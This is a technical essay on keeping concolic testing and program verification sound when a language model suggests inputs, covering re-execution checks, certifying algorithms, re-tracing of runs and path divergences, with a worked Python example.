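# Keeping program search and verification sound when a language model proposes the inputs

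## Background: program search, suggested inputs and the meaning of soundness

Automatic test generation uses software to find inputs that make another program execute a line no earlier test reached, take an untried branch, or crash. Program verification aims to prove that a given fault cannot occur on any input. Researchers have added large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to both kinds of tool. The model reads source code and suggests, for example, an input to try, a piece of helper code, or a condition that should hold inside a loop.

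A wrong suggestion can look as plausible as a right one. Many of these tools therefore treat the model as an untrusted *proposer* and use a *check*, such as running the program or querying a logic solver, to decide whether to accept each suggestion. How much the check guarantees depends on the kind of suggestion and on what the tool reports at the end.

### How a tool searches for inputs

The simplest search tries random inputs. It does badly on ordinary code, because a random 32-bit integer satisfies a test like `x == 10` about once in four billion tries. *DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) demonstrates the problem on a toy air-conditioner controller that fails if it receives message 3 followed by message 0. Random search had to find one pair out of 2^64 and found nothing in hours. DART's method found the pair in seven iterations and under a second.

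That method treats the input as an unknown and the program's branches as conditions on it. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (Bailey and Nicholas, 2025) gives the example of a function that doubles its argument x and takes a particular branch if the result is 12. To reach that branch, x must satisfy x · 2 = 12. A condition that an input must meet for the program to follow a particular path is called a *path constraint*, and the software that solves it is an *SMT solver*. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, which means that the solver handles formulas over integers, arrays, bit vectors and other types as well as true-or-false variables. The solver can return values that satisfy the formula, here x = 6. It can also report that no values do, which rules out every input at once, or fail to decide, either by returning "unknown" or by reaching a time limit.

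*Concolic execution* combines such formulas with ordinary runs. The introductory example in DART is a function of two integers, x and y, that crashes if x ≠ y and 2x = x + 10. The tool first runs it on random values, x = 269167349 and y = 889801541. These pass the first test but fail the second, so the function exits normally. The tool records each test's result as a formula over the original inputs, first x ≠ y and then 2x ≠ x + 10. It then keeps the first formula, negates the second and gives both to the solver, which returns x = 10. The second run uses this x with the old y, which still differs from it, and the function crashes.

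On a larger program, each run can reveal more conditions to negate, so the loop continues until none are left or it reaches the time limit. Real software usually reaches the time limit first, because each independent `if` can double the number of paths, and thirty of them can produce about a billion.

*CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha), published in the same year as DART, extended the approach to inputs built from pointers and named it "concolic", from "concrete" and "symbolic". Industry adopted the wider family of techniques within a few years. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016) reports that such tools have run around the clock at Microsoft since 2008 and found nearly 30% of the bugs that file fuzzing (feeding a program large numbers of altered files) turned up during the development of Windows 7.

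### Where the search stalls, and why a guess can help

The DART example involves only simple arithmetic that the tool can analyze. At every branch, the loop needs a formula that connects the condition to the input and a solver that can handle that formula. Real programs often have branches where the tool can't build the formula or the solver can't handle it.

The tool loses the connection between an input and a result when the program calls outside code that the tool cannot analyze. Suppose a function passes its input x to such a library routine and then tests the result, a. The tool can record that a was 0 on this run, but not how a depends on x. Baldoni and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the tool can do little except try another random input and may never reach the other branch.

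In Python this is a common obstacle. *ConcoLixir* (Chen, Hong and Yu, 2026) builds on a tool that wraps each argument in an object holding both a value and a formula for that value. Many library functions accept the wrapper but return a plain value, which loses the formula. Chen, Hong and Yu call this *symbolic downgrading*; another name is *concretization*. DART did it on purpose when a program multiplied two unknowns, which its solver could not handle. DART substituted the product from the current run and continued.

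Other branches still have a formula, but the solver can't solve it. Chen and colleagues give regular expressions, JSON parsing, base64 decoding and hash computations as examples. Floating-point arithmetic is also difficult, and Bailey and Nicholas note that many solvers only approximate it. Cryptographic code is even harder. *Analyzing large programs using concolic execution*, part of the documentation for the analysis platform S2E, answers "Probably not" to a user who wants to get through such code. The first run gets through the routine because it follows concrete values, but the solver then gets stuck looking for an input that takes the other side of a branch. If the solver times out on a feasible path, the tool abandons the path and may miss a bug on it, as Eslamimehr (2026) points out in *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration*.

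The search can also fail while the solver keeps succeeding, if the solver's inputs reach only lines that earlier runs already covered.

An LLM can often help in these places because it does not have to solve anything. Its training text contains many dates, e-mail addresses and JSON files, so to write one that passes a format test, it mostly needs to recognise what the code tests for. In an example from *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026), a method enters one branch only if its arguments are a string beginning with "A" and the object `Mode.STRICT`. The tool sends the code and the path to the model instead of translating conditions on objects into solver formulas, and the model suggests `classify("Apple", Mode.STRICT)`.

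ConcoLixir still uses the solver to drive the search. The model supplies a batch of inputs before the search begins, and the tool calls it again only when the solver fails or coverage stops growing. After a solver failure, the prompt contains the source code and the uncovered lines, but no request to solve the formula that caused the failure. A single input that gets past a parser can help a lot, because the ordinary loop can then negate conditions in the code that runs after the parser.

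Guessing is less useful when the input must produce an exact computed value, such as a given cryptographic hash, because the code contains that value but no clue to which input produces it. *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?* (2025) also reports a more basic failure, in which some models occasionally described suitable values in prose when the task called for the values themselves.

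### Soundness and completeness in three kinds of tool

Researchers call many kinds of program analysis *sound* but mean different things by it. Xie, Naik and colleagues recall in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems* that a system in logic is sound if it proves only valid arguments. For bug detection, they call a tool sound if it can detect every error of a certain class. Godefroid and colleagues use the word in almost the opposite sense, calling the errors that DART finds sound because each one really happens. Baldoni and colleagues define the word as Xie and colleagues do. Concolic execution misses paths but reports only errors that occur, so it counts as "complete" in the survey by Baldoni and colleagues and as sound in the DART paper.

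In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Smaragdakis defines an analysis as sound if everything it claims is true, and complete if it claims everything that is true. Different analyses make different claims. A bug finder claims that certain bugs exist, while a verifier claims that none do. Negating the claim swaps soundness and completeness, so Smaragdakis can describe a sound verifier as a complete bug finder.

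The same mistake can therefore count as either failing. Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, gives the example of an analysis that wrongly labels reachable code as dead. In a style checker this causes only a false alarm, but an optimising compiler would delete code that the program needs.

Applied to the tools that matter here, with "complete" meaning that the tool gets there eventually, Smaragdakis's definition comes to this:

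| Tool | Typical report | Sound if | Complete if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug finder | "This input crashes the program" | every reported crash is real | it finds every crash that can occur |
| Coverage tool | "These inputs reach these lines" | the inputs really do reach every line on the list | it reaches every reachable line |
| Verifier | "No input violates this property" | every program it passes has the property | it passes every program that has the property |

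A coverage tool moves from the second row to the third if it reports that it has covered all *reachable* lines. This implies that the remaining lines are unreachable, and the tool has to meet the standard of a verifier for that part of its report.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. Meyer remarks that a bank could stop all card fraud by refusing every transaction, and a verifier that rejects every program is sound in the same trivial way. Rice's theorem shows that no tool can in general be both sound and complete for any nontrivial question about what programs do, so tool builders choose which property to give up. Concolic tools normally give up completeness, so they miss things, but what they do report has happened in a run.

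Verifiers have soundness gaps even without an LLM. Smaragdakis argues that no practical static analysis that tries to cover all behaviours of a whole program is sound for a full modern language. Soundness proofs apply to a restricted language that excludes features such as reflection and dynamic loading. An LLM-assisted verifier should be compared with existing tools as they are, including these gaps.

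### What a model can suggest, and what each suggestion claims

The least risky suggestion is a ranking. In LLM-C, the system Eslamimehr describes, the model orders unexplored branches by how likely they are to reveal a bug or new behaviour. A bad order wastes time, but it gives the tool no false claim about the program to report as fact.

An *input* that reaches the target proves that the target can be reached. Logicians call such an object a *witness*. One run of the real program shows whether a proposed input works. In *Cottontail* (2025), the model does part of the solver's job by filling in the missing piece of a structured text to satisfy a path constraint. The tool can still test the completed text by running the program on it, regardless of how the model produced it.

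A *path constraint* involves a larger claim, that the formula holds for exactly those inputs that follow the path. *Minimizing False Positives in Static Bug Detection via LLM-Enhanced Path Feasibility Analysis* (2025) presents LLM4PFA, a tool that filters out false warnings from bug detectors. Its language model writes the program's conditions as a script for the SMT solver Z3, and the tool uses Z3's answers to decide whether any path leads to the suspected bug. Z3 can solve the script correctly even when the script misrepresents the program. If the script includes a condition that the program doesn't impose, the tool can dismiss a real bug as a false warning.

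LLM-C also lets the model change constraints, for instance by replacing a hard non-linear formula with a linear approximation. An inaccurate formula does less harm here because the tool uses it to produce an input, then runs that input on the actual program.

*Helper code* is a stand-in, such as a library routine rewritten in a form that the solver can handle or a *harness*, the code that sets up the environment and feeds an input to the program under test. The implied claim is that the stand-in behaves like what it replaces wherever that matters. This is hard to ensure even without a language model. DART generated its harness automatically and let outside functions return any value of the right type, so a crash could depend on a value that the real function never returns.

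An *invariant* is a condition that holds when a loop starts and still holds after every pass through it. Because it must hold for any number of passes, checking it requires deduction.

The remaining verdict is that a line or path is *unreachable*, meaning that no input leads there. *RepoAudit* (2025) describes a bug-finding agent that relies on a language model for such judgements. In its example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finds that two conditions in a function contradict each other, rules out the paths that would need both, and reports the three that remain. This is quick, and the tool doesn't have to translate loops and pointers into logic.

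But the source code in the prompt may differ from the program that runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a case in which a disabled build option makes a helper function always return false, so a branch visible in the source can never execute. The deciding condition is about a hundred lines above the suspicious operation, in a function of roughly four hundred lines. A model that overlooks the build option will treat the branch as reachable. The paper's tool, EVIDENT, compiles the code under the actual configuration and relies on Eva, a conventional static analyser, for the verdict.

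The mistake in that case was a wrong "reachable", which we can at least challenge by asking for an input that reaches the line. A wrong "unreachable" is harder to catch because there is no input to run, and even a thousand runs that miss the line don't settle whether it can be reached. In ConcoLixir, by Chen and colleagues, the model never marks a path as possible or impossible. The search discards a path as infeasible only when the solver reports that its formula has no solution.

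## The formal argument: what running a suggested input proves

"Some input reaches line L" is a claim of existence, so one input that reaches L proves it. A tool that accepts an input only after running it and confirming that it reaches L can therefore use inputs from a language model without trusting the model.

Written out as a proposition, the argument is short.

*Proposition.* Let P be a program, E the environment it runs in, and L a line of P. Suppose a tool reports "L is reachable" only after running P in E on some input x and observing that the run reached L. Then every such report is true.

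*Proof.* Whenever the tool makes the report, it has run P on some x, and that run reached L. So there is an input on which P reaches L, namely x.

The proof assumes nothing about the source of x, so it holds even if the proposer is usually wrong or was built to deceive the tool. It also holds for any number of attempts. If a model made ten thousand bad suggestions, a check that wrongly passes one in a thousand would let through about ten, but this check would let through none. Namjoshi and Zuck give the general rule in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* for any check that examines a result together with a witness: the check is sound if every result it accepts meets the specification. Equivalently, a wrong result has no witness that passes, so no amount of searching will find one.

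Eslamimehr uses this reasoning to conclude that LLM-C, which runs every input from the model on the actual program, is sound as a whole. The proposition supports that conclusion for reports such as "this input covers this branch". It doesn't guarantee that the search will find anything, which depends on the model. If each suggestion independently has a 5% chance of reaching the target, sixty suggestions will include at least one success about 95% of the time. If the model never suggests an input that reaches the target, the search fails, but the tool doesn't falsely report a success.

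### The conditions behind the proof

The proof is two sentences long, so any false report has to come from a broken assumption.

The tool must run *the same program* that the report is about. In practice, testing tools often run a modified copy. Eslamimehr's prototype inserts listeners at the branch points of Java bytecode and runs the result inside Java PathFinder, an analysis framework from NASA. ConcoLixir passes the function wrapped arguments instead of plain ones. A Python function that tests `type(x) is int` takes one branch for a plain integer and the other for a wrapped one, so the tool could record a line that the original function never reaches on that input. Compilers can also make the tested program behave differently from the released one. Namjoshi and Zuck point out that the GCC compiler framework has more than 10 million lines of code, and that a compiler error may change a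 program's behaviour on only a tiny fraction of inputs. A crash in a test build is therefore not quite proof of a crash in the release build. The simplest remedy is to run each accepted input once more on the unmodified program that users will receive.

*The same environment* matters because a program's behaviour can depend on configuration files, library versions, the clock and the network as well as its arguments. Suppose a test machine has a debugging option switched on, and a suggested input reaches a line that only runs in that mode. The run proves that the line is reachable with the option on, but not that it is reachable on a production server where the option is off. Likewise, if helper code stands in for a missing library, the run is evidence about the program combined with the stand-in.

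Without *repeatable behaviour*, part of the argument still holds. If a program with several threads crashes once on input x, then a crash is possible, even if the next hundred runs end normally. But the developer may be unable to reproduce it, and a run without a crash no longer refutes a suggestion. If x causes a crash under only one thread ordering in a thousand, a single test run will almost certainly end normally, and the tool will wrongly reject x. To restore the argument, the tool can treat the thread ordering as part of the witness and replay it with the input.

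The tool also needs *correct observation*. A harness that counts every non-zero exit code as a crash will accept inputs that merely trigger an ordinary error message. The proof then fails at the step "observing that the run reached L", because the exit code alone doesn't show this. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) notes that an error goes unnoticed only if the program produces a wrong result and the checker also misses it. Both failures are rare with a conventional algorithm, but a language model often makes wrong suggestions, so nearly all the protection comes from the checker.

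This is a reason to keep the *trusted base* small, meaning everything that must work correctly for an accepted result to be true. Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) go further in *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* and prove checkers correct, using an automatic verifier for the checker's code and an interactive theorem prover for the mathematics behind it. Re-execution has a larger trusted base than those checkers because it relies on the operating system, the processor and whatever measures coverage.

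Finally, the check has to test the property one cares about. Chen and colleagues call line coverage "only a progress signal, not a correctness oracle", because reaching a line doesn't show that it does the right thing. Even a real crash may not be a bug. If a function's documentation requires a non-empty list, a crash on an empty list matters only if some caller can pass one.

A check can certify a false answer when the input breaks a precondition. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of binary search, which looks for a number z in a sorted array. To justify the answer "not present", the algorithm returns two neighbouring entries, one smaller than z and the other larger. In a sorted array, this proves that z is absent. But in the unsorted array 1, 9, 4, the neighbours 1 and 9 would pass the check for z = 4, even though 4 is in the array. The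 checker could first test whether the array is sorted, but that would require reading every entry, which binary search is designed to avoid.

### Why a false "impossible" escapes the check

For example, a branch might run only if `x*x == 441`, in a tool whose solver can't handle the multiplication. The model suggests 20. The tool runs the program with that input and rejects it, because the product is 400 and the program skips the branch. The model then suggests 21, and the run confirms that this input reaches the branch.

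Now suppose the model's answer is that no such x exists. This is as wrong as 20 was, but it includes no input to run. To refute it, the tool would have to find 21 on its own, and it queried the model because it couldn't do that.

Exhaustive testing can determine whether a property holds for every input if a short function takes a single 32-bit integer, since a computer can try every value. Two such integers have far too many combinations to try.

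A wrong claim that a branch is unreachable can also come with a convincing argument. In ordinary arithmetic, the condition `x > 1000 && x*x == 441` has no solution, since any number above 1,000 has a square above a million. But a Java `int` holds only 32 bits, and multiplication discards any higher bits. Squaring 2,147,483,627 therefore gives 441, so the branch is reachable. One run on that value would prove it, but the argument for impossibility wouldn't lead the tool to try it.

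If the model wrongly declares a branch unreachable, the harm depends on how the tool uses that reply. If the tool ignores it and keeps searching, it wastes only the request. If the tool drops the branch, it may never test the code behind it, so the search is less complete, but its list of covered lines is still correct. If the tool reports the branch as unreachable, its report is unsound. For example, suppose the tool has covered 90 of a function's 100 lines and the model has declared the other ten unreachable. If four of those ten are reachable, the tool can correctly report that it covered 90 lines, but not that it covered every reachable line, because it covered only 90 of 94, or about 96%.

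ConcoLixir avoids the problem through the format of the model's replies. The prompt asks for a Python list of inputs, and the tool discards any response it can't parse as one, so the model has no way to submit a claim of impossibility. Its failures can still cut the search short. When coverage stalls, the tool empties its pool of untried conditions and asks the model for new inputs. If none of them increases coverage, the main search ends, and only a small number of further requests can follow. A poor batch of suggestions can therefore leave lines uncovered that the solver might have reached. Because the tool's final report is the coverage it measured, this affects completeness but not soundness.

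LLM-C goes further and treats a solver's report that a path condition has no solution the same way it treats a timeout. It asks the model to alter the condition and tries again. If the solver was right, the new input can't follow the original path, but running the program shows which path it does follow.

Repeated failure doesn't prove impossibility either. Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, train a model to write Rust programs together with proofs that an automatic verifier can check. They label a problem "IMPOSSIBLE" if none of the model's attempts passes, and use the label to set the difficulty of new practice problems, where a wrong label does little harm. Their verifier is sound but incomplete, so it sometimes rejects a correct program. They therefore train the model only on accepted solutions, since penalising rejected ones would sometimes penalise correct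 programs.

### Program checking and certifying algorithms

Long before language models, researchers accepted answers from programs they didn't trust by checking those answers. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) started a theory of *program checking*, in which a checker examines a program's answer on one input at a time. The checker must accept if the program is correct on all inputs, and it must reject with high probability if the answer on this input is wrong. If the program is correct on this input but wrong on some other, the checker may accept or reject.

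The UC Davis course notes *Lecture 10* illustrate the idea with matrix multiplication. A program receives two n-by-n matrices A and B and returns S, supposedly their product. The checker picks a random vector r and compares Sr with A(Br). This takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the schoolbook method of multiplying A and B. If S is correct, the two vectors always agree. If S is wrong, they agree only when the errors in S cancel out in Sr, which is extremely unlikely for a random r.

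The checker must choose the random vector r after the proposer has given its answer S. A proposer that knew r in advance could construct a wrong S whose errors cancel for that vector. Re-execution doesn't require keeping anything secret from the proposer, because a bad input fails even if the proposer knows how the check works. Checks with a small chance of error can still give firm guarantees. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) bounds the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model's strategy, when the error rates of the individual checks have known limits.

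McConnell and colleagues describe *certifying algorithms*, which return a witness along with each answer so that a simple checker can examine the two together. Their introductory example asks whether a graph is bipartite, meaning that two colours are enough to colour its points so that every line joins points of different colours. The witness for "yes" is the colouring, and the witness for "no" is a closed loop with an odd number of lines. Colours would have to alternate around the loop, so with an odd number of lines, two points of the same colour would be joined where it closes. The user needs to understand only this argument, and can leave it to the algorithm designer to show that every non-bipartite graph contains such a loop.

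An error in LEDA, a library of graph and geometry algorithms, led Mehlhorn and Näher to this approach. Version 2.0 included a test for whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without crossing lines. The test reported that some planar graphs were non-planar. Users accepted this answer, partly because the underlying algorithm was known to be correct, and "non-planar" alone gave them nothing to check. In version 2.1, Mehlhorn and Näher corrected the error and made the test certifying. For a planar graph, it now also returned a description of how to draw it, and for a non-planar graph, one of two patterns that no planar graph can contain. At first, the certifying test's running time grew with the square of the graph's size, while the old test's had grown linearly. Finding an equally fast certifying version took a while.

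The check protects the user from wrong witnesses, whether they come from a certifying algorithm or from a language model that suggests inputs. But a certifying algorithm, by definition, also produces a valid witness for every permitted input, and a model may fail to find one.

Whether a "no" can have a certificate of its own depends on the problem. Namjoshi and Zuck describe the case of Boolean formulas, where the witness is an assignment of true and false values that satisfies the formula. If no such assignment exists, many solvers can output a proof that a separate program checks step by step. This proof may be far longer than the formula, whereas a satisfying assignment needs only one value per variable.

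Model checkers, which search the possible states of a program for violations of a property, have the same imbalance. *Certifying Model Checkers* (2001) explains that a failed check usually produces a counterexample that anyone can replay on the program, while a successful check produces no evidence. The paper shows how to extract a deductive proof from a successful check, so that both verdicts come with evidence. Several verification tools now write such evidence in a standard, machine-readable format, and *Certifying Software Verification* (Beyer, 2025) presents this work as an application of certifying algorithms.

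For programs in general, no format can provide a witness for every true "no". Namjoshi and Zuck discuss the halting problem, which asks whether a program ever stops. A witness for "it stops" is a number of steps, and the checker simulates the program for that many steps to see whether it stops. No algorithm can decide for every program whether such a number exists, but the checker can test any guess, even one from an unreliable source.

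Reaching line L is the same kind of event as halting, since we can make the program stop there. Suppose every unreachable line also had a finite certificate that a computer could check. A computer could then search simultaneously for a run that reaches L and for a certificate that none exists. One search would eventually succeed, which would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. The argument assumes unlimited memory. A real machine has finitely many states, but usually far too many to go through.

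Many individual lines can be proved unreachable. A model that labels a line unreachable can also generate a proof for a solver or proof checker to examine, but that check is deductive because the claim covers all runs of the program.

### The price of soundness when the check has to learn

Re-execution tests a suggested input by running the program on it. Other systems train a model to judge suggestions, and the soundness of that model's judgments can be hard to guarantee. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) calculate what such a guarantee requires for verifiers that check chains of reasoning one step at a time.

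In each round, the learner sees a problem and a chain of steps. It either accepts the chain or names the first faulty step, and then finds out the right answer. Accepting a faulty step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake. The learner begins with a finite set H of candidate verifiers, each a rule that accepts or rejects each step. One rule in H is always right, but the learner doesn't know which. The size of the set, |H|, measures how much the learner has to find out.

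If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining candidates drop out. The perfect verifier always remains, so the learner makes at most log₂|H| mistakes.

A learner that must never accept a faulty step can accept a step only if every remaining candidate accepts it. When it rejects a correct step, it may eliminate only one candidate, so the limit rises to |H| − 1.

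Balcan and colleagues show that some sets are this bad. In their example, each candidate rejects exactly one chain of reasoning and accepts all others. An adversary presents these chains one by one. Each time, one remaining candidate rejects the chain, so the sound learner must reject it too, and the adversary then reveals that the chain was correct. With 1,024 candidates, the sound learner can make 1,023 mistakes, while the majority rule makes at most ten.

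If the learner may make one soundness mistake, it makes only one mistake in total on that set. It can accept everything until it accepts the one faulty chain, which identifies the right candidate. The gain is smaller in general, but still large. For any set of 1,024 candidates, the paper's bound works out to at most 44 mistakes overall when one soundness mistake is allowed.

For some sets H of possible rules, a learner can make at most log₂|H| mistakes without ever accepting an illegal move. In a river-crossing puzzle with unknown rules, for example, the learner can accept only the moves it already knows to be legal. Each mistake is then a rejected legal move, which the learner knows to accept from then on.

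Completeness mistakes are often less serious than soundness mistakes, because the model can try again. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right. It will get 20 steps in a row right about once in a million tries. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model can try each one up to ten times, the chance of completing all 20 rises to about 98%.

Running the program shows whether an input reaches line L, so re-execution has nothing to learn. In the terms of Balcan and colleagues' theorem, H contains only one verifier, which is correct, so the bound of |H| − 1 is zero. The theorem matters when a trained model replaces the run, for example to judge whether a path is feasible. Even then, it describes the worst case over all sequences of examples, for a learner that is told the true answer after every round and has a perfect verifier among its candidates. A language model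 that judges feasibility may have no such verifier among its candidates, and in ordinary use nobody tells it afterwards whether it was right. The figure of 1,023 is therefore not a prediction for any actual tool, and a learned check may not be sound.

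## Re-tracing: deriving constraints from the actual run

Running a suggested input shows whether that input reaches the target. In *re-tracing*, the tool also collects the branch conditions from the run and passes them to the ordinary concolic loop, so the solver can derive further inputs from the suggestion. The constraints come from what the program did with the input, so they don't depend on the model's explanation of its suggestion.

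SAGE, a Microsoft tool for testing Windows programs that read files, derives new inputs by tracing a run on an existing one. Godefroid, Levin and Molnar explain its search in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* with a toy program that compares four input characters with "bad!" and crashes if at least three match. A run on "good" matches none of them and records four conditions. Negating these one at a time gives "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!", and repeating the process on the new inputs eventually covers all 16 paths through the program.

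The same procedure found a serious bug in the Windows code for animated cursors. This code checked the length of the first header record in a file but not of any later one, so a crash required two such records. Randomly altering existing files had missed the bug because every starting file had only one. SAGE also started from a valid file with one record, and the trace of that run contained 341 conditions. SAGE had no information about the format, but after 7,706 tests and about seven and a half hours, it had turned another part of the file into a second header record.

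Godefroid, Levin and Molnar ran ten searches on a media parser, five starting from valid files and five from zeros or random bytes. All five searches from valid files found crashes, but only one of the others did. A language model that can write one valid file may therefore be useful even if that file does not reach the target. In ConcoLixir's experiments, the full system covered more lines than the model's starting inputs did without tracing.

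### Proxy objects and instrumentation

A tracer has to calculate with both ordinary values and formulas. In Python, it can replace each argument with a *proxy object* that holds both. The online textbook fuzzingbook builds such a proxy step by step. When a function computes `3 * n`, Python calls the proxy's multiplication method, which multiplies the value, builds the matching formula and returns a new proxy holding both results. A comparison such as `3 * n > 100` likewise returns a proxy for true or false.

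An `if` statement needs a plain true or false, so Python calls the proxy's `__bool__` method. There, the tracer records the branch by adding the formula to a list if the value is true, or the negated formula if it is false. The method then returns the plain value, and the program continues as usual, with no changes to its source code.

In one of the textbook's examples, a function decodes the web-address text `a%20d`. Decoding these five characters produces 14 conditions, such as "the second character is %". Given these conditions unchanged, the solver returns `A%20B`, a different string that follows the same path.

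A proxy tracks only the operations that its author has implemented. The textbook's integer proxy leaves out bitwise operators, so `n & 1` works but returns a plain integer, and the formula is lost without an error. Library calls can lose the formula in the same way. A proxy can also send the program down a different branch than a plain value would, so Chen and colleagues' ConcoLixir runs each input twice, once with proxies to collect constraints and once with plain values to measure coverage. The coverage measurement therefore excludes lines that only a proxy can reach.

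The alternative is *instrumentation*, extra tracking code that a tool builds into the program. DART inserts it into C source code. The inserted code keeps a table, separate from the program's own memory, that maps memory addresses to formulas. It updates the table whenever the program assigns a value and records the condition at each branch. SymCC adds the tracking during compilation, which makes it fast. Dresel, Payer and colleagues build their concolic tool SymCTS on SymCC in *It's Not You, It's Me*. Chen and colleagues note that tools for compiled programs can include library functions in the analysis, which avoids the loss at those calls.

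SAGE records a run of the unmodified program at the level of machine instructions and replays the recording to build the formulas. If the program loads an input byte, subtracts one and jumps when the result is zero, the replay produces the condition "byte − 1 = 0" or its negation. This works for any source language and tests the code that Microsoft ships, including any errors the compiler introduced. The recording also fixes the outcome of every random or timing-dependent event, so a replay always gives the same constraints.

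*Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ConcoLLMic, which uses language-model agents instead of a conventional symbolic engine, so a model's mistakes can enter the constraints themselves.

### A worked example

The following function accepts a tag made of two capital letters, a hyphen and four digits, and then tests a number n.

```python
def route(tag, n):
    if re.fullmatch(r"[A-Z]{2}-[0-9]{4}", tag):
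        if 3 * n > 100:
            if n % 7 == 2:
                target()
```

Only about one in ten million random seven-character printable ASCII strings match the pattern. A language model can read the pattern and write a matching tag straight away. Suppose it suggests the tag AB-1234 and n = 5.

The tool runs the function on the suggested values. The tag passes, but 3 · 5 is 15, so the second test fails and the function ends without reaching the target. The trace contains one condition, 3n ≤ 100, which the tool negates. The solver returns 34, the smallest whole number for which 3n > 100.

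The tool now runs AB-1234 with n = 34. Since 3 · 34 is 102, the second test passes. Dividing 34 by 7 leaves a remainder of 6, so the third test fails. The trace contains 3n > 100 and n mod 7 ≠ 2. The tool keeps the first constraint and negates the second, and the solver returns n = 37. The third run passes both tests and reaches the target, because 3 · 37 is 111 and dividing 37 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

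The model supplied the tag, which the solver couldn't have found without a formula for the pattern. The solver did the arithmetic, which the model got wrong when it guessed 5. Other solvers might have returned different numbers. For example, n = 100 also satisfies 3n > 100 and happens to leave a remainder of 2, so it would have reached the target one run earlier.

### If the model described the path instead

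If the tool skipped the trace and asked the model which conditions the first run had met, some wrong answers would do little harm. For example, if the model overlooked the factor of 3 and answered n ≤ 100, negating that condition would lead to n = 101. The second round would then give n = 107, which reaches the target because 3 · 107 is 321 and 107 leaves a remainder of 2. Running these inputs would show that they were useful even though the model's formula was wrong.

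The tool could also catch some errors by substituting the input into the model's answer. If the model reversed the comparison and answered 3n > 100, the input n = 5 wouldn't satisfy it.

A false condition that happens to fit the input is more dangerous. Suppose the model correctly gives 3n ≤ 100 but adds that n must be a single digit, perhaps because it has seen only n = 5. The value 5 satisfies both conditions, so substituting it doesn't expose the false one. The tool negates 3n ≤ 100, keeps the other condition, and asks the solver for a single-digit n with 3n > 100. The solver correctly reports that none exists, so the tool drops the branch and never tries 37, which would have reached it.

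Re-tracing prevents this false "impossible", since the function never tests whether n is a single digit and the trace therefore contains no such condition.

### What concretization leaves out

The pattern test in the example was a library call that returned an ordinary match result, and this concretization left the trace with no formula for the first `if`. The constraint for the final path, 3n > 100 and n mod 7 = 2, therefore doesn't restrict the tag. An empty tag with n = 37 satisfies the constraint but fails the pattern.

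Godefroid's *Higher-Order Test Generation* calls a path constraint *sound* if every input that satisfies it follows the path, and *complete* if every input that follows the path satisfies it. The constraint here is complete but unsound. It is reliable only for tags known to pass, such as AB-1234.

In the three runs above, the tag stayed the same. DART and SAGE preserve the old value of any input that the solver's answer doesn't mention. In Chen and colleagues' pseudocode for ConcoLixir, the tool instead combines the solver's answer with the function's default arguments. Taken literally, the pseudocode would run n = 34 with the default tag and fail at the pattern unless that tag happened to match.

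The solver can change the tag too. Suppose the function has a fourth test, `tag[0] == "Z"`, just before the target. A string proxy can record this comparison, so the run with AB-1234 and n = 37 adds the condition that the first character is not Z. Negating that condition requires a tag that begins with Z, and the solver can satisfy it with the one-letter string "Z". The tool predicts that this input will pass all four tests, but the program rejects it at the first. A run that leaves its predicted path is a *divergence*.

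Concretization can also make a reachable branch look unreachable. Suppose the function also requires n to be less than the tag's checksum, which a library computes, and that the checksum of AB-1234 is 20. The run with n = 5 then records the constraint n < 20. Passing the test 3n > 100 requires n to be at least 34, so the solver reports no solution. This result rules out the branch only for this tag. Another tag might have a checksum of 90, which would allow n to be 34 or more.

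DART, by Godefroid and colleagues, clears one flag whenever it replaces a product of two unknowns with a concrete value, and another when the program follows a pointer that depends on the input. It concludes that no input causes a crash only if its search ends with both flags still set. Otherwise it starts again from new random inputs and continues until it finds a bug or runs out of time. A tool that doesn't keep track of these cases can't treat the solver's "no solution" as proof that a line is unreachable.

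### Detecting divergences

The tool detects a divergence by comparing the branches it predicted with the branches the program took. SAGE can store the prediction as a string of bits, one per branch. DART makes the comparison during the run and, at the first mismatch, stops and restarts with random inputs.

Godefroid and colleagues give an example in which a function first tests whether x³ > 0. If the test is true, the function crashes when x > 0 and y = 10; otherwise, it crashes when x > 0 and y = 20. DART's solver can't handle the cube, so the first test adds no condition to the trace. Suppose the first run has a negative x and takes the second branch. To reach the crash in that branch, DART solves for x > 0 and y = 20. But a small positive x has a positive cube, so the program takes the first branch instead.

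The DART paper calls the second crash unreachable, which is true if integers can't overflow. But if 32-bit results wrap around, the cube of 1,291 is negative, so x = 1,291 and y = 20 cause the crash. The C standard leaves this overflow undefined, so the outcome depends on the compiler. DART itself doesn't rely on the paper's argument, because cubing an unknown input clears the flag it needs to report that no crash exists.

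As long as a tool reports only crashes it has observed, a divergence wastes a run but can't cause a false report. Some tools add their own conditions to the path constraint, for example that an array index stays within bounds, and look for inputs that violate them. Godefroid advises running every such input before reporting a bug, since an unsound constraint could otherwise cause a false alarm.

### How often runs diverge

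Godefroid, Levin and Molnar measured divergences in several early SAGE runs and often found rates above 60%. They list several likely causes. To save time, SAGE concretized all multiplication, division and bitwise arithmetic. It didn't handle some processor instructions or pointers that depended on the input, and it may have lost track of some values. The tested programs also behaved slightly differently from run to run.

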